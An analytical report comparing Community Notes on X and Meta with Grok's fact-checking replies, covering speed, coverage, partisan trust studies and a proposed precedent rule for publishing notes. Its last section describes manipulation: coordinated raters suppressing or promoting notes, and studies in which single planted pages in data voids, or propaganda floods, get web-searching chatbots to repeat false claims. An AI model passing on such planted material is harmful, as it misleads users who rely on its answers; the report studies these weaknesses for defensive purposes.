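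Meta's system is harder to judge. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, counted 1,669 notes about US politics between 4 October and 3 November, or about 54 a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta put its average output on all subjects at 240 notes a day. X published about 310 a day worldwide in the ten months to August 2026, based on the totals in Laprevotte's data. Meta's output is substantial given that its count covers almost only the United States, but it is small compared with the amount people post on the three platforms.

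Outsiders can't calculate how many false posts Meta's notes missed, or why, because Meta releases only the notes it displays, not the rejected notes, the ratings or the requests. The Oversight Board understood Meta to have promised data comparable to X's, but Meta declined to discuss its plans with Mantzarlis. Laprevotte cites the board's finding that Meta had published only 6% of proposed notes, compared with roughly 10% on X. The new system reaches further than fact-checking in one respect, because contributors can add notes to politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking, although Mantzarlis found relatively few such notes.

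### When silence is better

The designers of Community Notes defend leaving some posts without a note on the grounds that a note one side finds unfair may reduce trust in all the others. This is also an argument against requiring less agreement before showing a note. X could easily increase coverage that way, but readers might then take each note less seriously, including the notes on scams and fake photographs that people of all parties now accept.

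A high bar for displaying notes can limit the harm from a false one. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an MSNBC clip of large crowds at a No Kings protest in Boston in October 2025. A contributor drafted a note wrongly claiming that the video was from 2017. X never displayed the note, but contributors could see the draft, and someone took a screenshot. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted, and MSNBC faced accusations of manipulation. If X had displayed the note, every reader of the clip would have seen the false correction under an official label.

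This is a good argument for waiting while a note's accuracy is in doubt, but it is less convincing for the Pratt notes, where the doubt was whether one camp would accept county records.

The designers' argument depends on one unpopular note greatly reducing trust in the others, an effect they assume but do not measure. A study summarised by EconoTimes gives some indirect support for their caution. It found that displayed notes had less effect on the spread of political posts than of other posts, even though both sides had already approved those notes. Notes that one side had rejected would probably have even less effect. But a small effect on a post with 4.6 million views could matter more than a large effect on a post that few people see.

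### Who sees the answer

A displayed note sits directly under the post, where every later reader can see it. Grok's replies sit further down in the thread, and Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply gets only 44 impressions. The notes' greater reach per post can outweigh Grok's wider coverage. Suppose 1,000 doubted posts each get 100,000 views, and X displays notes on 33 of them, each after 80% of the views have already happened. The notes would be visible in 660,000 views. One median Grok reply under each of the 1,000 posts would produce 44,000 impressions in total, and ten under each would produce 440,000.

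These figures are only illustrative, and the median does not reflect the few Grok replies that had large audiences. The two kinds of view also differ in value, because someone who asked Grok a question wants the answer, while many people who scroll past a note will not read it. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted Grok's replies or changed their minds, so the benefit to each person who asks is unknown.

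The effect of notes on sharing is better established. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that a displayed note reduced later reposts by 46%. Laprevotte gives a range of 45–62% from several studies. The *Nature Communications* study that EconoTimes summarises put the reduction in later spread at 61.2%, using posts shared more than 431 million times in total. Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. In Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*, Keith Coleman of X cited research in which deletions rose by 80%.

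The 46% reduction applies only to engagement after a note appears. Laprevotte cites research finding that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. Preventing 46% of the remaining 20% reduces the total by only about 9%. If the same note had appeared at the halfway point, the reduction would have been 23%. The *Nature Communications* study shows the same contrast between effects before and after display, with an estimated reduction of only 14.9% in total engagement across the system.

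For the ballot post, this means a note displayed on the evening after the claim appears might stop nearly half of later reposts, but most of the claim's eventual audience would already have seen it. Grok could have told a doubtful reader about the April figure much earlier, provided its search found the November roll, but it would have told hardly anyone else.

### Publishing by precedent

Ratings cause most of the delay, so one remedy is to require fewer of them. The main scoring model holds back notes with few ratings, even when those ratings are good. Laprevotte proposes a precedent rule, under which X would publish a note if its ratings were at least as strong as those of several notes already published.

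The rule begins by placing each rater on one side of the viewpoint scale, using the factor that X's software has learned. It then records four numbers for each side:

- **Support** is the sum of the amounts by which ratings exceed what each rater usually gives.
- **Opposition** is the sum of the amounts by which ratings fall below it.
- **Raters** is the number of people who rated the note.
- **Distant raters** is the number of those who are far from the middle of the scale.

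A cap on each rating's contribution prevents one very enthusiastic or hostile account from dominating the totals. Raters at the ends of the scale matter because a note's strongest opponents are often among them, and a note they haven't yet seen may look more acceptable than it is.

One note's evidence beats another's only if it is at least as good on all eight numbers. The table gives invented figures for a new note about the April voter roll and for an older note that X published.

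| Evidence | New note, negative side | New note, positive side | Older note, negative side | Older note, positive side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Opposition | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Raters | 14 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Distant raters | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The new note has more support, less opposition and more raters of both kinds on each side, so the older note counts as a precedent for it. The older note's subject doesn't matter. If only one distant rater on the positive side had seen the new note, the comparison would fail regardless of the other seven numbers.

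In Laprevotte's main version, a note needs at least five precedents and total support of at least 3.0, roughly the amount from eight typical favourable ratings. No note that X has marked unhelpful may have evidence at least as good on all eight numbers. The note must also still pass these tests if one more rater on either side opposes it as strongly as the cap allows. If that rating added 0.6 to the opposition in the example, the new note's opposition would rise to 0.8 on the negative side or 1.0 on the positive side, and the older note would still count as a precedent in both cases.

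Under the current formula, a mildly favourable rating can push a note back below the threshold. Under this rule, a rating above the rater's usual level can only add to the support and the number of raters, so it can't make the note fail as long as the precedents and the estimates of each rater's habits stay fixed.

Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's public ratings in the order they arrived. The precedents came from before 10 November 2025, and the test covered 857,256 notes written between then and the end of August 2026. X published 91,670 of these notes, and the rule would have published 105,019, including 69,074 of the same ones. The rule would have added 35,945 notes that X did not publish and missed 22,596 that X did. Laprevotte therefore suggests using the rule alongside X's existing system, which would keep all the current notes and increase the number published by 39.2%.

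The rule was faster than X by a median of 0.9 hours on notes that both would publish, after allowing for X's processing time and stabilisation period. That is a modest gain, given that the median displayed note in Wack and Warren's sample came more than seven hours after the first question. The average lead was 9.3 hours because the rule was much faster on notes that X was very slow to approve. The slowest tenth of notes took at least 35.6 hours on X, compared with 18.5 under the rule. The time saved could be valuable for a post that spreads over several days, but the note may still come too late for an election-night rumour.

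The added notes seem reasonably good. X sometimes asks contributors to rate randomly chosen notes, which avoids relying on people who came across the post in their feed. These raters marked the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X would publish and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. About a third of the notes that the rule approved early no longer met its conditions when their status locked. If X rechecked the added notes until that point and removed those that failed, 22,351 would remain, and these raters marked them helpful 91.0% of the time. However, some notes would appear and then vanish, which the stabilisation period is meant to prevent.

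X might get a similar benefit from a smaller change, loosening its newer Gaussian scorer. The random raters liked the notes added by a looser version slightly better than those added by the precedent rule. Loosening the main scoring model worked less well. When Laprevotte lowered its threshold until it published as many notes as the rule, the notes it published were worse. The evidence for publishing more notes is therefore stronger than the evidence for using the precedent rule to choose them.

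Coverage would also remain low. If the 39.2% increase applied evenly to doubted posts, the share with a displayed note would rise from 3.3% to 4.6%. The actual share would probably be lower, because some added notes would go on posts that already display one. The rule would also do little for the Pratt notes, which had many ratings and strong disagreement. The rule helps notes that people on both sides like but too few have rated. The median added note had only 6.4% unhelpful ratings. A note that one side rejects would have too much opposition from that side to have enough precedents.

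A replay cannot fully test the rule, however much past data it uses, because people gave their ratings while most of the added notes were hidden from the public. A displayed note may attract different raters, including supporters of the post's author who hurry to vote it down. Early display could also encourage contributors to write more, or annoy them if the extra notes seem poor. The replay also cannot measure how many reposts an earlier note would have prevented or whether readers would have found it fair. To find out, X would have to use the rule on a random selection of live posts and compare them with the rest.

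## Whom opposing camps believe

A fast correction is of little use if the people who most need it reject it. Suppose a note or a Grok reply about the April voter figure reaches someone who wanted the ballot post to be true. That reader may stop believing that the county counted more ballots than it had voters (belief change), regard Grok or the people behind the note as honest and competent (trust in the source), or accept the procedure as fair even though the verdict went against their side. Studies often call all three "trust", but any one can occur without the others. Belief change is enough to stop a single rumour, but a system that handles many disputes also needs people to accept its procedure, because every camp will lose some disputes.

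Corrections can change the behaviour even of people who distrust their source. Glauser describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans, led by Cameron Martel, in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false information by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. Among participants with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16%. A source can therefore be effective and still lose political support, as Meta's fact-checkers did.

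### Two assistants, two parties

On X, Republicans and Democrats have begun to consult different AI assistants. Rand, a co-author of *@Grok Is This True?*, calls this a first sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees". The paper's February 2026 version covers about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity. In a summary of the results, Rand reports that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity.

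These figures measure use, which is only loosely related to trust. Grok is the platform's own assistant, so people can use it without deliberately choosing it. Grok's verdicts also don't favor Republicans. Users in both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts, and both assistants were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. It would be useful to know whether Republicans kept consulting Grok after it ruled against them, but most of the users Bobek and colleagues sampled asked it only once, which is too little experience to judge a fact-checking procedure by.

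Renault and his co-authors also measured belief directly, in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI assistant's verdict made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Rand adds that trust in Grok was highly polarised. The split over Grok appeared only when participants knew the source, so the likely cause is Grok's name rather than the content of its answers.

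Grok's political reputation may be the opposite of how people perceive its answers. *AI's Political Architecture* describes research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer on how Americans perceive the major models released by late summer 2025. Participants judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing, and even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost every model. If Grok's answers do come across as left-wing, Republicans who prefer it are probably responding more to its owner and marketing than to what it writes.

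A more neutral style may help somewhat. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes an earlier Stanford study in which both parties perceived a left-leaning slant, and reports that developers can prompt many models to take a more neutral stance that more users trust. This finding concerns trust on questions where a model can reasonably set out both sides. On the ballot post, a model can use neutral words, but a neutral verdict would get the facts wrong.

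### An assistant from the other side

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether a chatbot with a partisan slant persuades only its own side. They built two chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and the system prompts told each to reflect the matching ideology. Both also had to cite a fact-checking source where possible. Participants saw example outlets for each bot, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Nobody told them the bots' politics, but most worked them out.

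In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned one bot about four headlines and the other bot about the remaining four, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people each chose one bot and used it for all eight. The table gives the average change in trust, in points on the same scale.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
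|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Participants rated their trust in the headline, so the experiment measured belief change. It did not measure whether they trusted the bot or thought its procedure was fair.

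The bot's politics made little difference. Correct verdicts on false headlines reduced trust equally well whichever side the bot seemed to be on. For true headlines in the first experiment, a bot on the participant's own side did slightly better, but the effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.11, where 0 means that the two sets of ratings overlap completely and 1 means that they do not overlap at all. A bot from the opposing camp was least persuasive when it confirmed news that the participant would rather not believe. For a true headline four steps from the participant's position on a seven-point political scale, the fitted equation implies that the gain in trust was about 0.1 points smaller for each further step between participant and bot.

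Participants rated the same headlines twice, with a compulsory conversation in between, and some may have changed their ratings because they felt the researchers expected it. This could inflate all the figures in the table. It matters less for the comparison between the bots, because the same pressure applied to both.

The two experiments varied different things, which may explain why the results seem to conflict with the split over Grok. The bots built by He and colleagues were slanted but had no reputation, and nearly all their answers cited several sources. Grok has a famous owner whom one party likes much more than the other. Readers may accept slanted sources more readily than a bot whose name they associate with the other side. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

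People must also be willing to consult an assistant before it can persuade them. When participants could choose, 88.8% of liberals and most moderates picked the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. So even if an opposing assistant can change minds, few liberals and only about a third of conservatives would ask it. People who chose the right-leaning bot also got a slightly less accurate one.

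### Believing a wrong verdict

The most worrying result is in the table's second row. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Participants could read the sources and ask unlimited questions, but on average they still followed the wrong verdict. Wrong verdicts were fairly rare, so these averages are less certain than those for correct verdicts.

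*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the same kind of harm with a much weaker model. In the experiment, 2,159 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It labeled four of the true headlines as false and the other 13 as uncertain. Among participants who had to read the fact checks, belief in the four true headlines labeled false fell by 12.75 percentage points.

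Overall, ChatGPT's checks did not significantly improve discernment, the gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people believe. Human-written fact checks widened that gap by 18 points, but they contained better information, so the result doesn't establish that people trusted humans more. These results are also a poor guide to current assistants. In the 2026 experiments, GPT-5.1 with web search labelled roughly nine in ten headlines correctly, so its average effect was clearly beneficial.

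Uncertain answers had different effects in the two studies. In the 2024 study, belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure. In the 2026 study, the verdict "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, though in the first experiment it also lowered trust in true ones. The newer bots had to open with a one-word verdict, whereas ChatGPT often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information, which readers could take as mild support. When a bot declines to judge a headline, its wording may therefore matter nearly as much as the fact that it declined.

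### What people assume about machines

Learning that a text comes from an AI seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* that the messages shifted views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and that most participants believed the labels. The messages argued about policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes, so the study measured changes in opinion, not factual belief. Still, it suggests that the trouble with Grok's name is not simply that Grok is an AI.

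Ratings of the source are less favourable to AI. *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 480 participants saw fact checks randomly attributed to a human, an AI or the two working together. Its measures closest to trust in the source were perceived quality and attitudes. Checks attributed to an AI were associated with lower perceived quality and more negative attitudes, while attributing them to a human and an AI together raised perceived quality. Yet both the AI and the combined source more strongly evoked the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective and precise than people.

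People can see an algorithm as objective and still think it lacks human judgement. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found that trust among 291 Americans depended on both perceptions. Participants were more likely to see a lack of human judgement when a system based its decision on evidence than when it looked for typical features of fake news, although they understood the evidence-based approach better. An AI arbiter should weigh evidence about the ballot post, but doing so may also make people think it lacks human judgement.

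*AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) found that people saw an AI as less credible when it appealed to authority. For the ballot post, this favours quoting the two registration totals and linking to the roll, rather than writing that officials have rejected the claim.

These three experiments used health, scientific or general social topics, or tested features of the system instead of party conflict. They are useful evidence on how people judge machines, but they can't establish that human-AI collaboration would satisfy both parties in an election dispute.

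### The crowd or the explanation

Supporters of Community Notes often argue that people accept corrections more readily from fellow users than from experts. The best test of this in the available research is *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024). A politically balanced group of 1,810 Americans looked at 36 real posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw the misleading posts with a bare warning that experts had found them misleading, some with the same kind of warning attributed to community fact-checkers, and some with the text of a real Community Note that X had displayed. A control group saw no corrections.

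The researchers converted participants' ratings of each correction's trustworthiness to a scale from 0 to 1. The notes averaged 0.63, the expert warnings 0.59 and the community warnings 0.57. After adjusting for differences between participants and posts, replacing an expert warning with a note raised trust by 4.8 percentage points. Replacing it with a bare community warning lowered trust by 1.3 points. Attributing a warning to the community instead of experts did not raise trust, so the gain from notes must have come mainly from their explanations.

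A second experiment, with 675 people, supported this. It added a community warning to the note so that the researchers could compare the warning alone with the warning plus an explanation. The explanation raised trust by about 5.4 points overall, by 6.7 among Trump supporters and 3.5 among Biden supporters. This estimate combines results from two experiments, so it is less reliable than a comparison within one.

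Neither experiment included an explanation attributed to experts. A professional fact-checker who wrote the same two sentences with the same link might have earned at least as much trust as the note. So the study is good evidence that people prefer a correction with an explanation to a warning without one, but it doesn't show that they prefer Community Notes to professional fact-checking, which normally includes an explanation too.

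Bridging may still have contributed indirectly to trust in the notes, because every note in the study had already passed the bridging test, which tends to favour specific, tactful wording. Readers may have liked that wording without caring who had selected the notes. An AI assistant could in principle write the same way, so the notes' advantage in trust is less distinctive than it first appears.

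Even with explanations, Biden supporters still rated notes higher than Trump supporters did, at an average of 0.68 versus 0.58. This difference was twice as large as the gain from replacing an expert warning with a note. That gain was smallest, at 2.3 points, when Trump supporters read a note on a misleading post that favoured their side.

X's team replaced the Community Notes heading "This is misleading information" with a gentler one. In the second experiment, however, adding an explicit warning to the note lowered trust by 2.6 points among Biden supporters but raised it by 2.5 points among Trump supporters. The gentler approach may therefore not win over the more sceptical party.

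Drolsbach and colleagues also measured belief by asking people how misleading each post was. Notes helped people recognise misleading posts more than expert warnings did. But bare warnings made people more willing to believe accurate posts that carried no warning, which improved their judgement in this experiment because every misleading post had a warning. Overall, notes improved people's ability to tell misleading posts from accurate ones by 6.4 points and expert warnings by 6.1, which is not a significant difference, even though people trusted notes more.

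### Accepting a ruling against one's own side

Surveys should ask about trust and fairness separately, because a single trust rating would hide the difference between them. *I don't trust them* (2024), a survey about fact-checking sources, asked participants how trustworthy a source was and then whether it dealt fairly with all sides or tended to favour one. A Democrat might consider a conservative outlet competent but one-sided, or a panel of ordinary users fair but poorly informed.

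Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, came closest to measuring acceptance of a procedure. They asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans how legitimate they considered hypothetical groups that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. According to Glauser's summary, both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to laypeople, but a jury of laypeople could match or surpass experts in perceived legitimacy if it was large, represented the political groups equally and let its members consult one another.

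Community Notes only partly resembles a jury with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Many people can rate a note, but X doesn't require equal numbers from each side. Its algorithm adjusts for the imbalance mathematically, which is harder to see and explain than a balanced jury. Raters also judge notes individually, without having to discuss them. The study's results therefore support a politically balanced crowd more than they support Community Notes as it exists. A single AI model has no jurors to balance.

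People approve more readily of a hypothetical jury than of a real one that has just rejected a claim they wanted to believe. In an older experiment summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, partisans read a correction attributed to human experts, an AI, a crowd, or experts working with an AI. Both Democrats and Republicans rated corrections as less credible when they refuted something negative about the other party. Drolsbach and colleagues found a similar but milder effect. Trust in corrections averaged 0.58 when the misleading post suited the participant's politics and 0.62 when it suited the other side's.

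A drop of four points is encouragingly small, but both studies asked only about individual corrections. A Republican might rate one unwelcome note as fairly trustworthy and still think the system is biased after seeing that it corrects Republicans more than twice as often as Democrats. Grok's verdicts also go against Republicans more often. Acceptance of both systems therefore depends heavily on how Republicans interpret this imbalance, which experiments with a few balanced posts can't measure.

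People also have to know that X requires agreement between opponents before they can count it in a note's favor. The heading "Readers added context" shows that other users were involved, but not that those users usually disagree. Someone could reasonably mistake the note for a majority opinion, which few Americans consider a good reason to believe something. Martel told Glauser that people are likely to trust notes if the process behind them is transparent and reasonable. The published code makes the process transparent to researchers, but most readers will never look at it.

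### AI against the crowd

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two systems is a 2025 experiment with 1,450 Republicans, which Hegemann describes in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*. In a simulated social media feed, participants saw 12 posts endorsing false or misleading statements by Donald Trump and five endorsing true ones. Some of the posts carried labels attributed to fact-checkers, "other users" or AI. Hegemann recorded whether participants liked, shared or commented on each post.

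Participants engaged with 57.5% of the unlabelled misleading posts. An AI label reduced this by 2.3 percentage points and a label from other users by 2.1, with no significant difference between them. A fact-checker label reduced it by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from zero. AI's advantage over fact-checkers remained in further checks, but other users' advantage over fact-checkers did not. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) suggests as an explanation that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment did not test this.

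Engagement is also not one of the three outcomes that matter here. Someone can believe a post without sharing it, or comment on it to object. The sample contained no Democrats, so the results can't show whether both parties would respond alike. The labels "AI" and "other users" left out what is most distinctive about each system on X, which is Grok's reputation and, for Community Notes, the agreement of people from opposing camps.

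None of these experiments tests the same correction both as a verdict from Grok and as a note that people on opposing sides found helpful. A good trial would keep the text and link identical, perhaps two sentences about the April figure and the November roll, and randomly attribute them to Grok, an unnamed AI, a group of users, or users who usually disagree. Some participants would also see how the source reached its answer. Attributing the same text to a professional fact-checker would add the comparison missing from the research on notes.

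Such a trial would have to ask separately whether participants believed the claim, trusted the source and considered the procedure fair. It would also have to include some wrong corrections, since a label that makes people accept every answer would be dangerous. Most importantly, it would have to follow the same Democrats and Republicans through many rulings, including several against their own side, because after a single ruling researchers can't easily tell whether someone rejects the procedure or only dislikes the answer.

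## Manipulation by outsiders and by owners

A system that both camps accepted as fair would be valuable to control. Someone who wanted the ballot post to go unchallenged could organise raters to keep the note about the April figure hidden, or publish a web page backing the false claim and hope that Grok finds it. The company that runs both systems could manipulate them more easily, because it writes Grok's instructions and the code that scores the notes.

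### Organised raters

Bridging makes it hard for a thousand like-minded accounts to get a note displayed on their own, because the scoring formula attributes much of their support to their shared viewpoint. But a group could still manipulate ratings by voting down good notes, or by pretending to hold opposing views so that their agreement seems to cross viewpoints.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated manipulation by outsiders. They ran X's published algorithm on about 1.8 million artificial ratings of 20,000 invented notes by 10,750 invented raters. They gave each note a true level of helpfulness, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes exactly. Some raters were saboteurs who marked down good notes that leaned one way and otherwise rated honestly. When saboteurs made up about 20% of raters, every good note on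 the targeted side stayed hidden, while notes on the other side were unaffected. A smaller group was enough if the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate along political lines. In the most vulnerable case, 5% of raters could hide 90% of the good notes they targeted.

X's reliability filter excludes raters who too often disagree with the system's results. It excluded the saboteurs while they were rare, but began to classify them as reliable once there were enough of them to change the results.

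The 5% to 20% range is a share of all raters, so it is hard to tell how many people a manipulation campaign would need. The X data that Truong and colleagues used contained about 1.15 million raters, and 5% of those is roughly 58,000 accounts. But a median note has only 37 ratings, and 5% to 20% of those is about two to seven. A real campaign would target a few notes rather than the whole system, so it would probably need far fewer than 58,000 accounts, though the simulation doesn't show how many fewer.

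The simulation also gives the saboteurs some unrealistic advantages, since they always know which notes are good enough to display and never lose interest. Truong and colleagues modelled the main formula and the reliability filter, but not X's attempts to detect accounts that rate together. Helpfulness in the simulation is a number assigned to each note, so the results don't directly measure how many accurate corrections would disappear.

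Even without saboteurs, the simulated system failed to display many good notes. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left out only 1.3% of the notes that deserved to be shown. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it left out at least 30%.

The scoring algorithm also doesn't distinguish coordinated raters from sincere ones. People who believe that officials stole votes from Spencer Pratt would produce much the same ratings as people who agreed in a chat group to block every correction.

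Selvam and colleagues examined the second danger, a group whose accounts imitate agreement between opponents to get a poor note displayed. They used X's data from January 2025 and considered only notes less than two weeks old, since the status of older notes is locked. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the display threshold. The figure was 7.0% if the group's accounts were assumed to imitate a narrower range of viewpoints. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be promoted with so few ratings.

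Across all notes below the threshold, including those just short of it, the share was as high as 31.6%. The 10.7% figure is a better measure of the danger because it excludes the near misses. Laprevotte's work suggests that some of these are good notes that too few people have rated. Displaying one of those early would do little harm.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note costs about $30, mostly for maintaining accounts. All these figures cover only the main formula, not X's other safeguards. They also assume that nobody else rates the note afterwards, although a displayed note attracts new raters who may vote it down. Because of other simplifications, a more careful group might need fewer ratings than the researchers calculated.

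### What X has done about it

X looks for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often and can discard all their ratings. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and it requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. X has also deployed a new safeguard designed by Selvam and colleagues. It calculates a second score from only the ratings that X asked contributors to give, and X withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. This is harder for a coordinated group to defeat because it can't choose which notes X asks its members to rate. If X sampled 1% of raters, the group would need about a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost from $30 to around $3,000.

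That is still easy for a national campaign to manage, though reusing the same accounts makes them easier to catch. The check can stop X from displaying a note that a group has promoted, but it can't restore one that a group has suppressed. X could restore it by discarding the group's ratings, if it identified the group in time.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there. Because of these ties, the research led to a change in the live system, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing a weakness in their own product. But their estimate of the new safeguard's strength comes from a cost model. An independent team could now test it with fresh data, which would be more convincing than the designers' assessment.

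### Five accounts in a British election

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the notes. During the 2024 UK general election, five accounts worked to remove notes from posts by then prime minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They regularly wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts unhelpful. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

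The analysis covered 84 posts, on which an unusually high proportion of displayed notes later lost their status. Indicator says only that the effort "appears to have resulted" in the losses. Some of the group's arguments were correct, some of its attempts failed, and other raters may have disliked the same notes. Nobody has established who ran the accounts, and the Conservatives, Labour and X did not answer requests for comment before publication.

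Still, five accounts are very few. Notes that have just passed the threshold are fragile, so a handful of hostile ratings in the first days could plausibly matter. The case also predates the requested-ratings check, but that check wouldn't have helped because the group was hiding notes, not promoting them.

Accusations of this kind come from both sides. The Federalist's *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (2024), an article in a conservative American magazine, alleged that Kamala Harris's campaign organised volunteers to manipulate X and block unwelcome notes. This remains an allegation by a partisan publication, useful mainly as a sign of mutual suspicion about the ratings. Such suspicion could damage trust in the notes even where nobody is cheating.

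### Pages written for machines

An AI arbiter has no raters for outsiders to recruit, but it draws on the web, where anyone can publish. It is most vulnerable on subjects with little reliable material, known as data voids. The ballot post could easily involve one, because few people write about a small county's voter roll until a rumour starts.

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published a single page on each of 56 such subjects, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of answers. The rate was 42.3% for pages on websites that search engines could easily find. The assistants attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted material they used, so about 22% of all answers passed it on without one.

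Users could do little to protect themselves. The study found no large differences between assistants, though it was too small to rule out modest ones. Asking sceptically reduced the success rate slightly. An earlier comparison, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), likewise found that asking as a believer instead of a fact-checker had a small but significant effect on the credibility of the sources cited.

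Guerra and colleagues chose subjects on which their page would have little competition, and they counted an answer as affected even if it cited the page with a warning. The 31% is therefore not a failure rate for political questions in general. It is most relevant to the first hours of a local rumour, before officials or reporters have published anything.

Assistants have more sources to choose from for well-known politicians and parties, but they still differ in which ones they use. Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, collected 3,861 answers about 13 American and Japanese parties from versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They classified each cited source by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Some assistants relied mainly on primary sources, while others more often cited sites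 where almost anyone could post. Answers about governing parties cited easy-to-publish sites more than answers about opposition parties did. The researchers measured only exposure to manipulation, since they did not plant anything or look for false content.

Assistants handle propaganda much better when reliable pages exist. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026 the researchers asked six chatbots two questions about each story, a neutral one and one that assumed it was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a historic site that Russia had shelled, all six rejected the premise. The chatbots left the falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary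 search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse.

When asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president, ChatGPT included a warning that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a separate test, NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot answered the same question using material from the same campaign. Copilot gave the false figure as fact, with no warning about its source, and cited a site from a network of 13 fake news outlets reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

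### Flooding, scarcity and time

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots by flooding the web with articles comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and NewsGuard found that ten major chatbots repeated its arguments about a third of the time. Guerra and colleagues cite later research by Alyukov and colleagues that disputes this explanation, attributing the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids rather than flooding.

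The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is the volume of bad articles, companies need to block the networks, but if it is a scarcity of reliable ones, publishing one good article on each false claim may do more than blocking many bad ones. The evidence from 2026 favours scarcity, though it doesn't exclude volume. A single page was enough in the data-void experiment, and NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were few.

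It is hard to tell whether the assistants are improving. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of its audit tests in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the figure above 28% in January 2026. But each audit uses claims in the news at the time, so a harder or easier set could account for much of the change. The latest audit also tested 11 chatbots instead of ten.

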